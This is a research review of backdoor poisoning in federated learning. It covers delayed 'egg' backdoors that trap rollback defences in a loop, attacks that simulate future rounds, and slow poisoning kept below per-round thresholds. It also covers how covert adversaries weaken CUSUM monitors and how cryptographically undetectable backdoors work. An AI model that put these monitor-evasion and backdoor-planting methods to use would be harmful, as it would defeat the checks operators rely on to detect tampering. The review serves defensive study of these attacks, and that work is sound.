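Backdoors with rarer triggers lasted longer in some experiments. Striped walls made a more durable trigger than green cars, and phrases with common openings, such as "like driving", made backdoors that faded sooner than unusual phrases did. Even the "like driving" backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that honest clients hold data resembling the common triggers and so overwrite those backdoors. The BackFed results only partly support this pattern. On the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, a backdoor that used rare inputs stayed above 50% for 198 rounds after the attack, compared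 with 48 for a fixed patch. On CIFAR-10, the patch lasted 263 rounds, while the rare-input backdoor barely reached 50%.

**Which weights honest clients change (partly tested).** The embedding explanation for word models is plausible, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues did not test it separately. Better evidence comes from Neurotoxin, an attack that confines the backdoor to weights that honest clients rarely change. In a comparison in *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (Wen, Geiping and colleagues, 2022), Neurotoxin made an ordinary attack last longer but was slow to take hold. Dao and colleagues add that the benefit depends on whether the malicious clients train on the same data. If they don't, each client picks different weights, and together they change some that honest clients also change.

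Almost all these experiments measured how long a backdoor lasted. But the timing of the first visible symptom is what matters for BaFFLe and similar defences, and a condition that prolongs a backdoor doesn't necessarily delay that symptom.

### When the effect of an update depends on later rounds

A check that compares two consecutive models treats the effect of an update as complete once the server has averaged it. That can't be quite right, because the clients in the next round start from the model the update has altered. Let p be the change that a poisoned update makes to the global model, and let Hₜ(G) be the combined change from honest clients who start round t from a model G. Then

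Gᵗ⁺¹ = Gᵗ + p + Hₜ(Gᵗ)

Gᵗ⁺² = Gᵗ⁺¹ + Hₜ₊₁(Gᵗ⁺¹)

In the second line, p has an effect both as part of Gᵗ⁺¹ and by changing what the honest clients learn from there. Their training might cancel p or, as in a revival, build on it.

Wen and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this. Earlier attacks optimised the backdoor only for the current round. In their attack, the attacker simulates several later rounds of honest training, using its own data in place of everyone else's, and chooses an update for its effect on the simulated future models. The server capped the size of each update, which rules out ordinary model replacement.

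In the CIFAR-10 test with data divided unevenly among clients, the attacker took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds of the first 500, and training continued to round 2,000. Only 100 of the 20,000 updates were malicious. In the run that Wen and colleagues plot, the ordinary attack kept a backdoor accuracy of about 25% after the attack period, and the forward-looking attack kept about 65%. Averaged over five runs and all rounds after the last poisoned update, backdoor accuracy was 47.6% for the ordinary attack and 73.8% for the forward-looking one. The forward-looking attack also had a large advantage in word prediction (31.3% against 11.0%) but only a slight one in tweet sentiment (29.9% against 26.9%).

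When the attacker simulated more rounds, the backdoor took hold faster, but the longest simulation didn't give the most durable backdoor. The backdoor lasted longest when the attacker considered only the last simulated round, though it was then much slower to appear. So how quickly a backdoor appears and how long it lasts are separate properties, and an attacker can give up some of one to gain more of the other.

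This is good evidence that the effect of an update can depend on future rounds, and that an attacker can predict those rounds well enough to use them, but it isn't evidence of a delayed anomaly. Wen and colleagues wanted backdoors that worked early and persisted, and they aimed for good performance on ordinary data in every simulated round. They measured backdoor accuracy but not when a monitor might have noticed an anomaly. They also found that defences such as Krum and median averaging stopped the attack, which they had built for servers that only cap the size of updates.

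### Poisoning that builds up slowly

The sudden jumps in backdoor accuracy all come from enlarged updates. An attacker who sends updates of ordinary size needs many rounds. Nguyen and colleagues let one attacker take part in every round for 200 rounds without enlarging its updates. Average backdoor accuracy over the eight patches reached between 86% and 99%, depending on the dataset. Main-task accuracy rose slightly on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, since honest training had continued.

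*STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which four agencies jointly trained a model to spot crimes and accidents in surveillance video. One malicious agency taught the model to ignore incidents filmed in low light. When it attacked only occasionally, main-task accuracy fell by an average of 1.7%, within the 2 to 3% by which it fluctuated anyway. At its peak, the backdoor made the model miss 56.7% of the low-light incidents, and backdoor accuracy stayed above 25% for an average of 336 rounds after the attack. Continuous attacks reached a higher peak, 77.1%, but lowered main-task accuracy by 7.5%, which an operator could well notice. At one setting they also wore off in 53 rounds, compared with 250 for the less noticeable occasional attack.

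An attack that takes effect gradually can still noticeably reduce accuracy. *Federated Art Chase* (2026), a study of models that several parties fine-tune together, includes a label-flipping attack, which has no trigger and teaches the model wrong labels. In the strongest version, the attack's success rate passed 50% only in round 6 and 80% in round 7, and accuracy on clean images fell to 87.9%. With FLTrust, a defence that gives less weight to updates that disagree with the server's own trusted data, the success rate reached 80% in round 9. So a defence that weakens an attack without stopping it can also slow it down.

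Slow poisoning is a problem for the immediate-anomaly assumption even if each poisoned update has its small effect in the round it enters. When a defence compares each model with the previous one, each change may be too small to stand out. If the defence does eventually raise an alarm, going back one round removes only the last change.

### What benchmarks measure now

BackFed is a fair guide to current practice because it is designed to make attack experiments comparable. Its main tests start with a converged model. Malicious clients make up 10% of the total and attack whenever the server selects them for 300 rounds, followed by 300 clean rounds. Dao and colleagues report the average backdoor accuracy over the last 30 rounds of the attack, the highest in any round, and the lifespan, which is the number of rounds after the attack in which backdoor accuracy stays above 50%. With plain averaging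 and a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, these were 58.2%, 70.5% and 263 rounds.

None of the three metrics measures the delay. They also hide revivals, because a backdoor that drops to 30% and returns to 70% can get the same lifespan as one that declines steadily. One result in the benchmark may be an example. With a defence called Robust Learning Rate, which reverses parts of the combined update when clients disagree, the rare-input backdoor on CIFAR-10 averaged only 2.8% accuracy in the last 30 attack rounds, but its peak was 100% and its lifespan 133 rounds. Taken at face value, those figures mean that backdoor accuracy rose after the poisoning had stopped. Dao and colleagues don't discuss this, and it may not be a true revival. The defence can damage the model even without an attack (main-task accuracy on FEMNIST was then 27.9%, against 74.8% for plain averaging), and a broken model that gives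 the attacker's label to every image also scores 100% on the backdoor. Round-by-round curves of main-task and backdoor accuracy would show whether the revival was real.

Backdoor accuracy can be high before poisoning begins. In the IBA attack, the attacker optimises the trigger against the current global model, and on CIFAR-10 such triggers worked up to 60% of the time before the attacker had sent any poisoned updates. Timing a backdoor from accuracy curves therefore requires subtracting the trigger's success rate on a clean model.

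Many studies stop too soon to detect effects in later rounds. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 19 studies of backdoors that several malicious clients plant together. Twelve report no clean period after the last poisoned update, so they couldn't have recorded a revival or any other late effect. Most of the rest followed the model for 30 to 120 rounds. Lian and colleagues argue that persistence is specific to an attack schedule, and that success measured while poisoning continues shows only exposure to the attack. The rarity of reported revivals is therefore weak evidence of how often they happen.

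### Deployed systems

All these measurements come from simulations. Bagdasaryan et al., Nguyen et al., Liu et al., Wen et al., Kaur et al. and Dao et al. report no backdoor incident in a production system, and none of them timed a backdoor in one. How quickly an anomaly would appear there can only be inferred.

According to Wen and colleagues, industrial systems widely cap the size of each client's update. In BackFed, such a cap reduced the backdoor accuracy of a one-round patch attack from 99.4% to 0% on CIFAR-10, and from 87.6% to 0.5% on FEMNIST. Repeated attacks still reached 48.9% and 66.9%, respectively. A common safeguard thus already stops the abrupt one-round attack, which provides the clearest evidence for an immediate anomaly, while the attacks that get past it build up slowly.

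Wen and colleagues note that researchers still debate how serious the threat to real systems is, because malicious clients are likely to be few and honest updates soon outweigh theirs. Dao and colleagues likewise warn that a fixed population with 10% malicious clients may not resemble a real deployment. In the Gboard run with 8.5 million contributing devices, 10% would have meant 850,000 compromised phones. With a far smaller share, a backdoor might never take hold, or might do so too gradually for any single round to look unusual. An operator can't tell from experiments with ten clients per round which of these to expect.

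## An experiment built to delay the anomaly

Tsutsui and colleagues set out to test timing, which the attack experiments described so far recorded as a by-product. Their study began as a master's thesis at the University of Tokyo and appeared at UbiSec 2023, a security conference. They asked what would happen to a defence that goes back one round if an attacker could delay the anomaly.

They considered this kind of defence more practical than inspecting updates, despite the extra time it takes, but they doubted whether going back one round is enough.

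Tsutsui and colleagues devised an attack that depends on backdoor revival. During the low phase before the revival, the model labels most trigger images correctly but is already moving toward a state in which the backdoor works. They call a model in this phase an "egg". If a poisoned update puts the global model straight into this phase, a monitor has no initial jump to detect. The honest clients then bring out the backdoor by training as usual.

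### The test

The model was a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, ten per round. This set-up was close to the one that Bagdasaryan and colleagues and Andreina and colleagues had used. The attack came after 1,000 rounds. The trigger was again a car in front of a striped wall, which the attacker wanted the model to classify as a ship.

The defence used ten validators, which measured the global model's accuracy on each class after every round. If a validator found that accuracy on any class had fallen by more than 20% from the previous round, it reported the drop and the server restored the previous round's model. One validator held 100 trigger images correctly labelled as cars, so the accuracy it measured on cars would collapse as soon as the backdoor became active.

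Tsutsui and colleagues first left the defence off and followed the share of those 100 images that the model got wrong. With an ordinary backdoor, the share rose in the round of the attack. With the delayed backdoor it stayed low in that round and rose in the next one, so the delay was one round. (This figure counts any wrong label, and not only "ship", so it is a little looser than backdoor accuracy. For a validator that checks accuracy by class, it is the figure that matters.)

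They then switched the defence on. It handled the ordinary backdoor, because it raised the alarm in the attack round and the server returned to a clean model, but it failed against the delayed backdoor.

A delay of one round sounds negligible. It was enough here because the rollback was also only one round long.

### How rollback becomes a loop

Suppose the poisoned update enters in round t, when the server turns Gᵗ into Gᵗ⁺¹. The table follows the defence from there.

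| Round | Ordinary backdoor | Delayed backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| t | The new model mislabels trigger images. A validator reports it, and the server restores the clean Gᵗ. | The new model, Gᵗ⁺¹, labels most trigger images correctly. No validator reports it, and the server accepts it. |
| t + 1 | Honest clients train from Gᵗ, and training continues. | Honest clients train from Gᵗ⁺¹, and the backdoor becomes active. A validator reports it, and the server restores Gᵗ⁺¹. |
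| t + 2 | Training continues. | Honest clients train from Gᵗ⁺¹ again, with the same result. The server restores Gᵗ⁺¹ again. |

With the delayed backdoor, every round after t ends with the server rolling back to the model it started with, Gᵗ⁺¹. Because the server has already accepted Gᵗ⁺¹ as clean, it does not check earlier models. Tsutsui and colleagues write that the "anomaly recurs no matter how many times the model is rolled back".

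From round t + 1 onwards, all the updates the server discards come from honest clients. The validator's report is accurate, since the model did get worse in that round and the honest clients' training changed it. But the same clients would have done no harm if they had trained from the clean Gᵗ. An operator who investigated the ten clients in round t + 1 would find nothing wrong with any of them, and the malicious client might not take part again for a long time.

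The backdoor therefore survives because the server keeps restoring the model that carries it, and training stops because the server rejects every successor to that model.

These two harms partly offset each other. While the loop lasts, the newest accepted model is Gᵗ⁺¹, in which the backdoor is inactive. A user with a picture of a car in front of a striped wall would usually get the right answer, but the model would no longer improve. If the operator lost patience with the rollbacks and switched off the check, training would resume and the backdoor would become active.

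A common complaint about this family of defences is that they can stall training. The attacker that Kabir and colleagues had in mind must poison every round to block BaFFLe completely, but here one accepted update is enough, and the attacker can then leave.

The waste could add up quickly in a large system. At the scale of Google's Gboard run, which got through about 79 rounds a day, a loop would discard roughly half a million device updates per day. (This is only an illustration of scale, as nothing suggests that Gboard used this kind of rollback.)

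### How long the loop would last

"No matter how many times" is stronger than any finite experiment can establish. The server picks different clients for each retry, and some selection might happen to move the model without bringing out the backdoor. Let r be the chance that a retry sets off the alarm, and assume that the retries are independent. The expected number of discarded rounds before one gets through is then

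r / (1 − r)

which is 9 if r is 0.9 and 99 if r is 0.99. The loop is permanent only if r is exactly 1. Even 30 rollbacks in a row would be weak evidence of that, since they would happen about a fifth of the time if r were 0.95.

Getting out of the loop wouldn't necessarily remove the backdoor either, because the model that finally passes the check may still be in the quiet phase. If the backdoor became active a few rounds later, the server would return to another quiet poisoned model and the loop would start again.

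On the other hand, a loop like this is very easy to notice. With a window of 20, the full BaFFLe system's highest false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 4.3% of clean rounds. If false alarms were independent and occurred at that rate, three clean rounds in a row would all trigger them less than once in 10,000 times. The experiment's automatic rule doesn't count consecutive rollbacks, but an operator who did just that would soon suspect that something was wrong with the restored model.

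So against this defence, the delayed attack is a poor way to hide a backdoor. It works better as sabotage, at least until a person intervenes.

### What the trigger images did

The validator with 100 trigger images had an advantage that real validators would almost never have. An even split of the CIFAR-10 training images among 100 clients gives each client 500, about 50 of them cars. If this validator had 50 ordinary car images as well as its 100 trigger images, 31 more errors among those 150 would lower the accuracy it measured on cars by more than 20 percentage points.

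Bagdasaryan and colleagues found only 12 pictures in CIFAR-10 of cars in front of vertically striped walls, so the hundred images were probably altered copies or came from somewhere else. Suppose one ordinary validator held all 12, along with 50 other car pictures, and a newly active backdoor made the model misclassify all 12. Accuracy on cars would fall by 12/62, or 19.4 points, which would not trigger the alarm.

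A realistic validator would therefore have to detect the backdoor through its side effects on ordinary pictures. If those effects were too small to cross the threshold, an ordinary backdoor would pass the check in the round it entered, and the attacker would not need a delay. The server would accept the active backdoor and continue training, so the loop would not occur. The loop requires a monitor that can detect the backdoor when it is active but not when it is dormant.

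The same happens if the special validator isn't always present. BaFFLe draws a new set of validators each round. If it draws ten from 100 clients, and only one of the 100 holds trigger images, that client would validate in one round out of ten. Nine times out of ten, the check would miss the round in which the backdoor became active, and later comparisons would show no fall.

The experiment is still informative about timing because its set-up is generous. If the validators had noticed nothing, the cause could have been a coarse threshold or too little data. But the alarm went off, and the recovery failed because the alarm came a round late. More trigger images wouldn't have fixed that, since the quiet model already answered most of them correctly.

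### Whether BaFFLe would have done better

The defence in the experiment is much simpler than BaFFLe, and the differences could change the outcome in either direction.

BaFFLe is more sensitive than a validator with a 20% threshold. In the invented example from earlier, accuracy on cars fell from 90% to 82.5%, and BaFFLe's validator rejected a model that the 20% threshold would have accepted. In the tests by Andreina and colleagues, BaFFLe also didn't need validators to have trigger images. It might therefore catch a delayed backdoor in the round it enters, by detecting small disturbances to ordinary classes while the model still classifies trigger images correctly.

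BaFFLe might also miss the backdoor, since a quiet model could plausibly disturb the ordinary classes less than an active one does. The share of mislabelled trigger images doesn't show whether this happens, because it measures activation. Tsutsui and colleagues demonstrated only a delay in activation and in visibility to one rather coarse monitor that had trigger images. To find out whether the delay extends to BaFFLe, someone would have to run the attack against it and record the errors on each ordinary class from the round in which the backdoor enters.

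If BaFFLe did accept the quiet model, the outcome would depend on how many validators noticed the backdoor when it became active. The simplified defence acts on a single report, whereas BaFFLe's main tests required five votes. If only a validator with trigger images saw the change, the others would outvote it, the active backdoor would stay in the model, and training would continue. If the change also disrupted predictions for ordinary classes enough to produce five votes, BaFFLe would restore the last accepted model, the quiet poisoned one, and enter the same loop.

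BaFFLe's longer history wouldn't end that loop. Only accepted models join the history, so the validators would judge each retry against the same past changes, and the server would restore the same model each time.

BaFFLe's quorum removes one weakness of the simplified defence. In that defence, a single malicious validator could halt training by sending a false report every round, without planting any backdoor.

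### How far the result extends

The result comes from one dataset, one network and one trigger, and the delay was one round. CIFAR-10 also favours the attacker, because it was the only one of Nguyen and colleagues' four datasets that showed a revival after a single attack. This method can't delay the anomaly where there is no quiet phase, as in the word-prediction models of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The same is probably true of keyboard prediction, one of the best-known uses of federated learning, although an attacker might find another way to delay the anomaly there.

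The attack still uses model replacement, so a cap on update size would probably hamper it, as it did the one-round patch attack in the BackFed benchmark. Spreading the poisoning over many rounds might get around the cap, but would make the timing much harder to control.

Tsutsui and colleagues accept that the obvious remedy, going back further, could deal with a delay of one round. They argue that whether an attacker could achieve a longer delay depends on whether longer revivals exist. Because earlier research had observed a revival lasting more than ten rounds, they draw the broader conclusion that "there is no way to prevent it absolutely".

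That last step is the weakest. A ten-round revival after an ordinary attack shows that a model can go through a low phase and come back, but not that an attacker can place a model at the start of such a phase and rely on it to stay there for ten rounds while honest clients keep training it. The experiment is some evidence against this, because the delay was only one round even though long revivals were already known on the same dataset with the same kind of network.

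A long revival may also raise no alarm, even a late one. The revival that Nguyen and colleagues saw took roughly 80 rounds, and backdoor accuracy rose by less than one percentage point per round on average. A validator who compared each model with the previous one would be unlikely to see a drop of 20% in any single round, even with plenty of trigger images. The backdoor would then return unnoticed, and the server would never roll back. This is arguably worse for the defender than the loop, but a longer rollback wouldn't help because the failure is in detection.

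The word "absolutely" is also too strong because the argument concerns only defences that wait for an anomaly and then roll back a set number of rounds. It doesn't apply to a cap on updates or to noise that the server adds in every round. Those defences have other problems, but delaying the anomaly wouldn't by itself defeat them, however long the delay.

A weaker version of the claim holds. Nobody has shown an upper limit on the delay, so an operator who chooses a rollback length in advance has no guarantee that it is long enough. The experiment demonstrated only a one-round delay, and a delay of ten or more rounds is conjecture.

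### Later work

No one appears to have published a replication of the experiment or tested the delayed backdoor against the full version of BaFFLe. Repeating the experiment on a second dataset with a few different triggers would show whether the one-round delay is typical and how often a retry escapes the loop.

In *Delayed Backdoor Attacks*, Ding, Yang and colleagues (2026) criticise the "immediacy assumption" in backdoor research, which is that a backdoored model misbehaves as soon as it meets its trigger. In the language models they study, the backdoor does nothing for a while even though the trigger keeps appearing in use. They cite the work of Tsutsui and colleagues as a precursor but don't count its delay as genuine, because the backdoor becomes active only through further training.

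The distinction is reasonable for a model that someone finishes, tests and then ships unchanged. A backdoor that needs more training would stay inactive in such a model, while the kind that Ding and colleagues built could still become active. The distinction matters much less in federated learning, where another round of training normally follows without the attacker doing anything.

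## What theory says about checks that see one round at a time

BaFFLe and the simplified defence that Tsutsui and colleagues attacked both look for a large change in a single round. An attacker could instead make changes that are too small to notice in any one round and let them add up. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) proved that this can work against a large family of aggregation rules, the formulas a server uses to combine what clients send. Their result concerns attacks that spoil training in general, not backdoors, but it shows precisely what a defence loses by ignoring earlier rounds.

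### Rules without memory

In their setting, the same n clients take part in every round. Each sends the server a gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest on a sample of its data, and the server moves the model the opposite way. All honest clients have the same kind of data, so their gradients differ only by random noise, with variance at most σ². A fraction δ of the clients are malicious. They can see everything the honest clients compute and can send whatever they like.

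A memoryless rule, such as taking the median value of each parameter, uses only the current round's gradients. The theorem covers a slightly wider class, called permutation-invariant rules, whose results stay the same when someone shuffles the gradients among the clients, with a fresh shuffle in each round. Every memoryless rule qualifies, because it never links a client's gradients across rounds. A rule that remembers earlier rounds but not who sent what also qualifies. This includes any rule that a server applies only to the totals from secure aggregation, since a total doesn't depend on the order of its parts.

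Theorem II requires the number of malicious clients, δn, to be at least 4(1 + ln t), where t is the number of rounds. For any permutation-invariant rule, there is then a training problem on which

E[f(xₜ)] − f(x*) ≥ c × δσ²/μ

Here f is the loss, xₜ the model after t rounds, x* the best possible model, c a constant, and μ the strong convexity, or how steeply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The left side is the expected excess loss, and longer training doesn't bring it below the floor on the right.

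The theorem doesn't specify c, but the proof arrives at 1/6 as an order of magnitude. With that value and a noise variance of 6, the floor is δ/μ:

| Malicious share | μ = 1 | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 2 | 20 |

Doubling the malicious share or the noise variance doubles the floor. Making the loss surface ten times flatter raises the floor tenfold, because honest gradients pull the model back less strongly when the surface is flatter.

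This is a worst-case result, so a given training run may suffer less. The condition on δn also excludes most of the experiments described so far. A run of 3,000 rounds would need at least 37 malicious clients, but those experiments usually had ten clients per round in total. But smaller groups may still be vulnerable. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 25 clients, five of them malicious, and used an existing attack that hides in the noise. Accuracy dropped significantly under every robust rule they tested without momentum.

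### How hidden deviations add up

Suppose 100 clients send gradients for one parameter, and the honest gradients have a standard deviation of 1. Ten malicious clients each shift their gradient by 0.5 in the same direction, which is well within the honest spread. This moves the average by 0.05, less than its random noise of about 0.1, so nothing looks wrong in a single round. Over 100 rounds, however, the shifts add up to 5, while the noise partly cancels out and adds up to only about 1. In a strongly convex problem, the honest gradients eventually offset the shift, so the attack causes a lasting error rather than unlimited drift.

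A more sophisticated memoryless rule can't solve this, because it may be unable to tell an attack from unusual but honest data. The proof compares two cases. In the first, all clients are honest, but one gradient in every 100 is very large because it comes from a rare kind of example. In the second, no such examples exist, and malicious clients send gradients that imitate the ones they would produce. With 1,000 clients, about ten large gradients arrive per round in both cases. They should influence the model in the first case but not the second. A permutation-invariant rule receives what looks like the same data in both and gives the same answer, so it must be wrong in at least one.

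The server could tell an attack from honest training if it recorded which client sent each gradient. Suppose there are 1,000 clients, and after 100 rounds the server has received about 1,000 large gradients. If every client is honest, each has sent about one on average. If 60 malicious clients sent them all, each of those has sent nearly 17.

### Averaging each client over time

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is worker momentum ("worker" is their term for a client). Instead of its latest gradient gₜ, each client sends a running average:

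mₜ = (1 − β)gₜ + βmₜ₋₁

With β at 0.99, the average covers roughly the last 100 gradients. This reduces the noise variance about a hundredfold, so the standard deviation in the example falls from 1 to about 0.1. A constant shift of 0.5 stays the same size but now equals five standard deviations instead of half of one, so a robust rule can detect it. Malicious clients can ignore the formula, but they now have to hide among honest messages that differ very little from one another.

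Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum, combined with a suitable robust rule, lets training converge despite the attackers. In their experiments, momentum generally improved every rule they tried. Centred clipping, which limits how far any client can move the result from that of the previous round, worked best.

Momentum works only if the server deals with the same clients throughout. If attackers can control a different set of clients in each round, the lower bound applies to all rules, even those that use past rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance to stop attackers from taking on new identities. That wouldn't be enough for a system like Google's Gboard run, where each device took part too rarely for the server to have many past updates to average.

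Averaging over time would also make an honest client with rare data stand out, just as an attacker does. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that all honest clients have the same kind of data.

### Why the theorem doesn't settle the question for backdoors

Karimireddy and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as "orthogonal to the training attacks discussed here". Their theorem is about how far the loss stays above its minimum. A backdoored model can have a loss very close to that minimum, because trigger inputs contribute little to the loss. So the theorem doesn't prove that backdoors can evade round-by-round checks, and the convergence proof for momentum doesn't rule out a backdoor.

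The theorem also assumes that the server has only the gradients. BaFFLe's validators have their own labelled data, which might let them distinguish the two situations in the proof. The theorem is therefore only an analogy for backdoors, suggesting that changes that can't be detected one at a time may be obvious to someone who keeps a record of them.

### A slow fall in accuracy

The same thing can happen to a monitor that measures accuracy. Suppose it raises an alarm when accuracy on a class falls by more than 20 points between consecutive models. Accuracy on cars starts at 90%, and slow poisoning lowers it by 4 points per round. After six rounds it is 66%, a fall of 24 points, but the monitor raises no alarm because accuracy fell by only 4 points in each round.

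A monitor that compared each model with the one from six rounds earlier would raise the alarm in the sixth round. It would still miss a fall of 3 points per round, which adds up to only 18 points over six rounds. Comparing with an older model would catch that, but changes from honest clients also accumulate over a longer gap and could cause false alarms.

The British statistician E. S. Page proposed a more flexible method in 1954, the cumulative-sum test or CUSUM. Let dₜ be the fall in accuracy in round t, with a rise counting as negative. Starting from S₀ = 0, the monitor computes

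Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

and raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. The allowance k stops small ordinary falls from building up. The sum can't go below zero, so a run of good rounds doesn't earn credit that would hide a later decline.

A common choice for k is half the change that the monitor is meant to catch, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook. For a fall of 4 points per round, k is 2, and each round adds 2 to the sum. If h is 6, the sum reaches h and triggers the alarm in the third round, when accuracy is 78%.

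Honest rounds also move accuracy up and down, so the threshold involves a trade-off. Suppose these honest changes average zero, have a standard deviation of 2 points and are independent of one another. Tables published by SAS, a statistical software company, then give these averages for k = 2:

| Threshold h | Rounds between false alarms | Rounds to detect a fall of 4 points per round | Rounds to detect a fall of 2 points per round |
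|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 259 | 2.7 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 1,963 | 3.8 | 17.4 |
| 7 | 5,341 | 4.3 | 21.8 |

Raising the threshold from 4 to 6 delays the detection of the faster fall by about one round and makes false alarms nearly eight times rarer. (In a real system, a dip in accuracy often reverses in the next round, so the changes wouldn't be independent and the exact figures would differ.)

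A monitor can be tuned for slower declines, but it still takes longer to detect them. With k = 1 and h = 12, it detects a fall of 2 points per round after 12.4 rounds on average. With k = 0.5 and h = 20, it detects a fall of 1 point per round after 37 rounds on average. Both settings produce a false alarm about once every 2,000 to 2,600 rounds. A patient attacker can do more damage before being detected. By the time of the alarm, the slowest attack has lowered accuracy by about 37 points, compared with 15 for the fastest one at h = 6.

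### When looking at one round is best

Statisticians call a check that uses only the latest measurement a Shewhart chart. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* compares a standard version, which raises an alarm at three standard deviations, with a CUSUM that has slightly fewer false alarms. When the average shifts by one standard deviation, the Shewhart chart takes 44 measurements to detect the change and the CUSUM takes about 10. For a shift of four standard deviations, the Shewhart chart is faster, taking 1.2 measurements while the CUSUM takes 2.0.

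Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) note in their survey *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the Shewhart chart, which judges each observation on its own, has the best possible chance of catching a change at the moment it occurs, for a given rate of false alarms. A check on one round is therefore a sensible choice if the immediate-anomaly assumption holds. It performs badly when the damage is spread over many rounds, because it ignores evidence from earlier rounds. An operator could run it alongside a test that accumulates evidence across rounds, as factories often do.

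An attacker who knows how the CUSUM works can weaken it. Normally its detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so an operator can make false alarms much rarer with little added delay. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the false-alarm limit and makes smaller changes when it is stricter. The delay can then grow in proportion to the time between false alarms. An operator who allowed one false alarm per 10,000 rounds might need a comparable number of rounds to detect the attack. In exchange, the attacker must change less in each round. The analysis assumes independent measurements, so it applies only loosely to a model in training.

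### Why a dormant backdoor leaves nothing to add up

The general form of the CUSUM adds up the logarithm of f₁(x)/f₀(x), where f₀(x) is the probability of a measurement x in normal operation and f₁(x) is its probability after the change. If the measurements follow a bell curve and only their average shifts, this amounts to adding up dₜ − k, where k is half the shift.

A dormant backdoor may leave every measurement on ordinary data just as it was. In that case f₁ and f₀ are identical, their ratio is always 1, and its logarithm is 0. However many rounds the monitor adds up, the total is still zero. For a very low false-alarm rate α, Xie, Zou and colleagues give the shortest achievable average delay as roughly

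|ln α| / D

where D is the average of that logarithm after the change. As D approaches zero, the delay grows without limit.

The sum can start to rise only when the backdoor becomes active and disturbs something the monitor measures. The round in which the sum last left zero is an estimate of when the change began. After a slow decline, this estimate would help an operator decide how far to roll back. With the one-round delay that Tsutsui and colleagues produced, it would be one round too late, because it would point to the round in which the backdoor became active.

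### Large and small deviations

Some recent theory concerns which backdoors a defender can stop at all. For federated learning, *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by how far the average malicious update lies from the average honest one. Outlier detectors and robust aggregation rules (the "anvil") work against large deviations. Removal methods (the "hammer"), which briefly retrain the combined model on clean data, work against small ones, because a weakly planted backdoor disappears before the retraining harms the model. Each type of defence leaves a range of deviations in which an attacker can succeed.

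To test this, Fenaux and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence and of every honest update. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, one malicious client was enough to defeat Krum (97.3% backdoor accuracy), a cap on update size (90.5%) and retraining on its own (87.5%). Multi-Metrics, a detector that combines several distance measures, failed against four malicious clients. When they followed Krum, FLAME or Multi-Metrics with retraining, the combination withstood every attack they tried. The results support their conjecture that some pair of defences leaves no gap, but don't prove it.

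The defence needs individual updates and a small clean dataset on the server, 2,000 images in the main example. Like other defences that act on every round, it doesn't depend on when an anomaly appears. However, the theory from Fenaux and colleagues covers only deviation within one round, so it doesn't rule out that retraining leaves a trace of the backdoor each time and that these traces add up. Their experiments show no sign of this.

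### Inspecting a model or checking it in use

Validators in federated learning inspect a model before anyone uses it. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, ITCS 2025) instead studies a defender that receives an input while the model is in use and must decide whether that input triggers a backdoor.

Inspecting a model before it is used can fail to reveal a backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how a malicious trainer can build a backdoor around a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model misbehaves only when the input carries a valid signature. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester who lacks the key and can only query the model can't feasibly find an input on which it differs from a clean version. For certain simple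 kinds of model, a backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who can read all the weights.

Christiano and colleagues set up their problem as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean function f and a distribution of ordinary inputs.
2. The game draws a trigger at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker produces a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs.
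4. The defender receives either the clean function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and must tell which.

A defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee a confidence of at most about 1 − C × ε × V or one half (a pure guess), whichever is higher. Here C is a constant and ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects. V is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible functions of the given type are by the largest number of inputs they can label in every possible way. If V is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, ε × V is 0.001 and the defender nearly always wins. If it affects one in 100, ε × V is 10 and the defender can guarantee no better than a guess.

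A backdoor that alters few inputs is easier to catch here because it makes the function unusual for its type. The defender learns a new function from a small random sample of the suspect function's answers. The sample probably contains none of the altered inputs, so the new function tends to give the clean answer on the trigger. The defender repeats this many times, takes a majority vote of the new functions' answers, and rejects the input if the suspect function's answer differs from the majority.

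This strategy can take far too long. Christiano and colleagues show that an efficient defence exists for any type of function that can be learned efficiently. If certain cryptographic tools exist, however, there is no efficient defence for general circuits of practical size. Large neural networks are also so flexible that the bound guarantees little unless the backdoor is extremely rare.

Two of the game's conditions are hard to meet in federated learning. First, the trigger must be random, because an attacker who could choose it could easily make the backdoor undetectable, but real attackers do choose their triggers. Second, the attacker changes the model only once, whereas a malicious client may return in later rounds.

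The distinction is still useful for timing, because a check on each input doesn't depend on which round the backdoor entered in or whether accuracy changed during training. It could catch a backdoor that had been dormant throughout training, provided the check was running when someone used the trigger. But it wouldn't tell the server which round to go back to.

### How the backdoor gets in

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) goes further than the cryptographic results. It describes a backdoored model that no test can distinguish from a clean one, however much computing power the tester has. In both this construction and the cryptographic ones, the attacker controls how the finished model is made. A malicious client has much less control, and the proofs don't show that such a backdoor would survive averaging and further training by honest clients.

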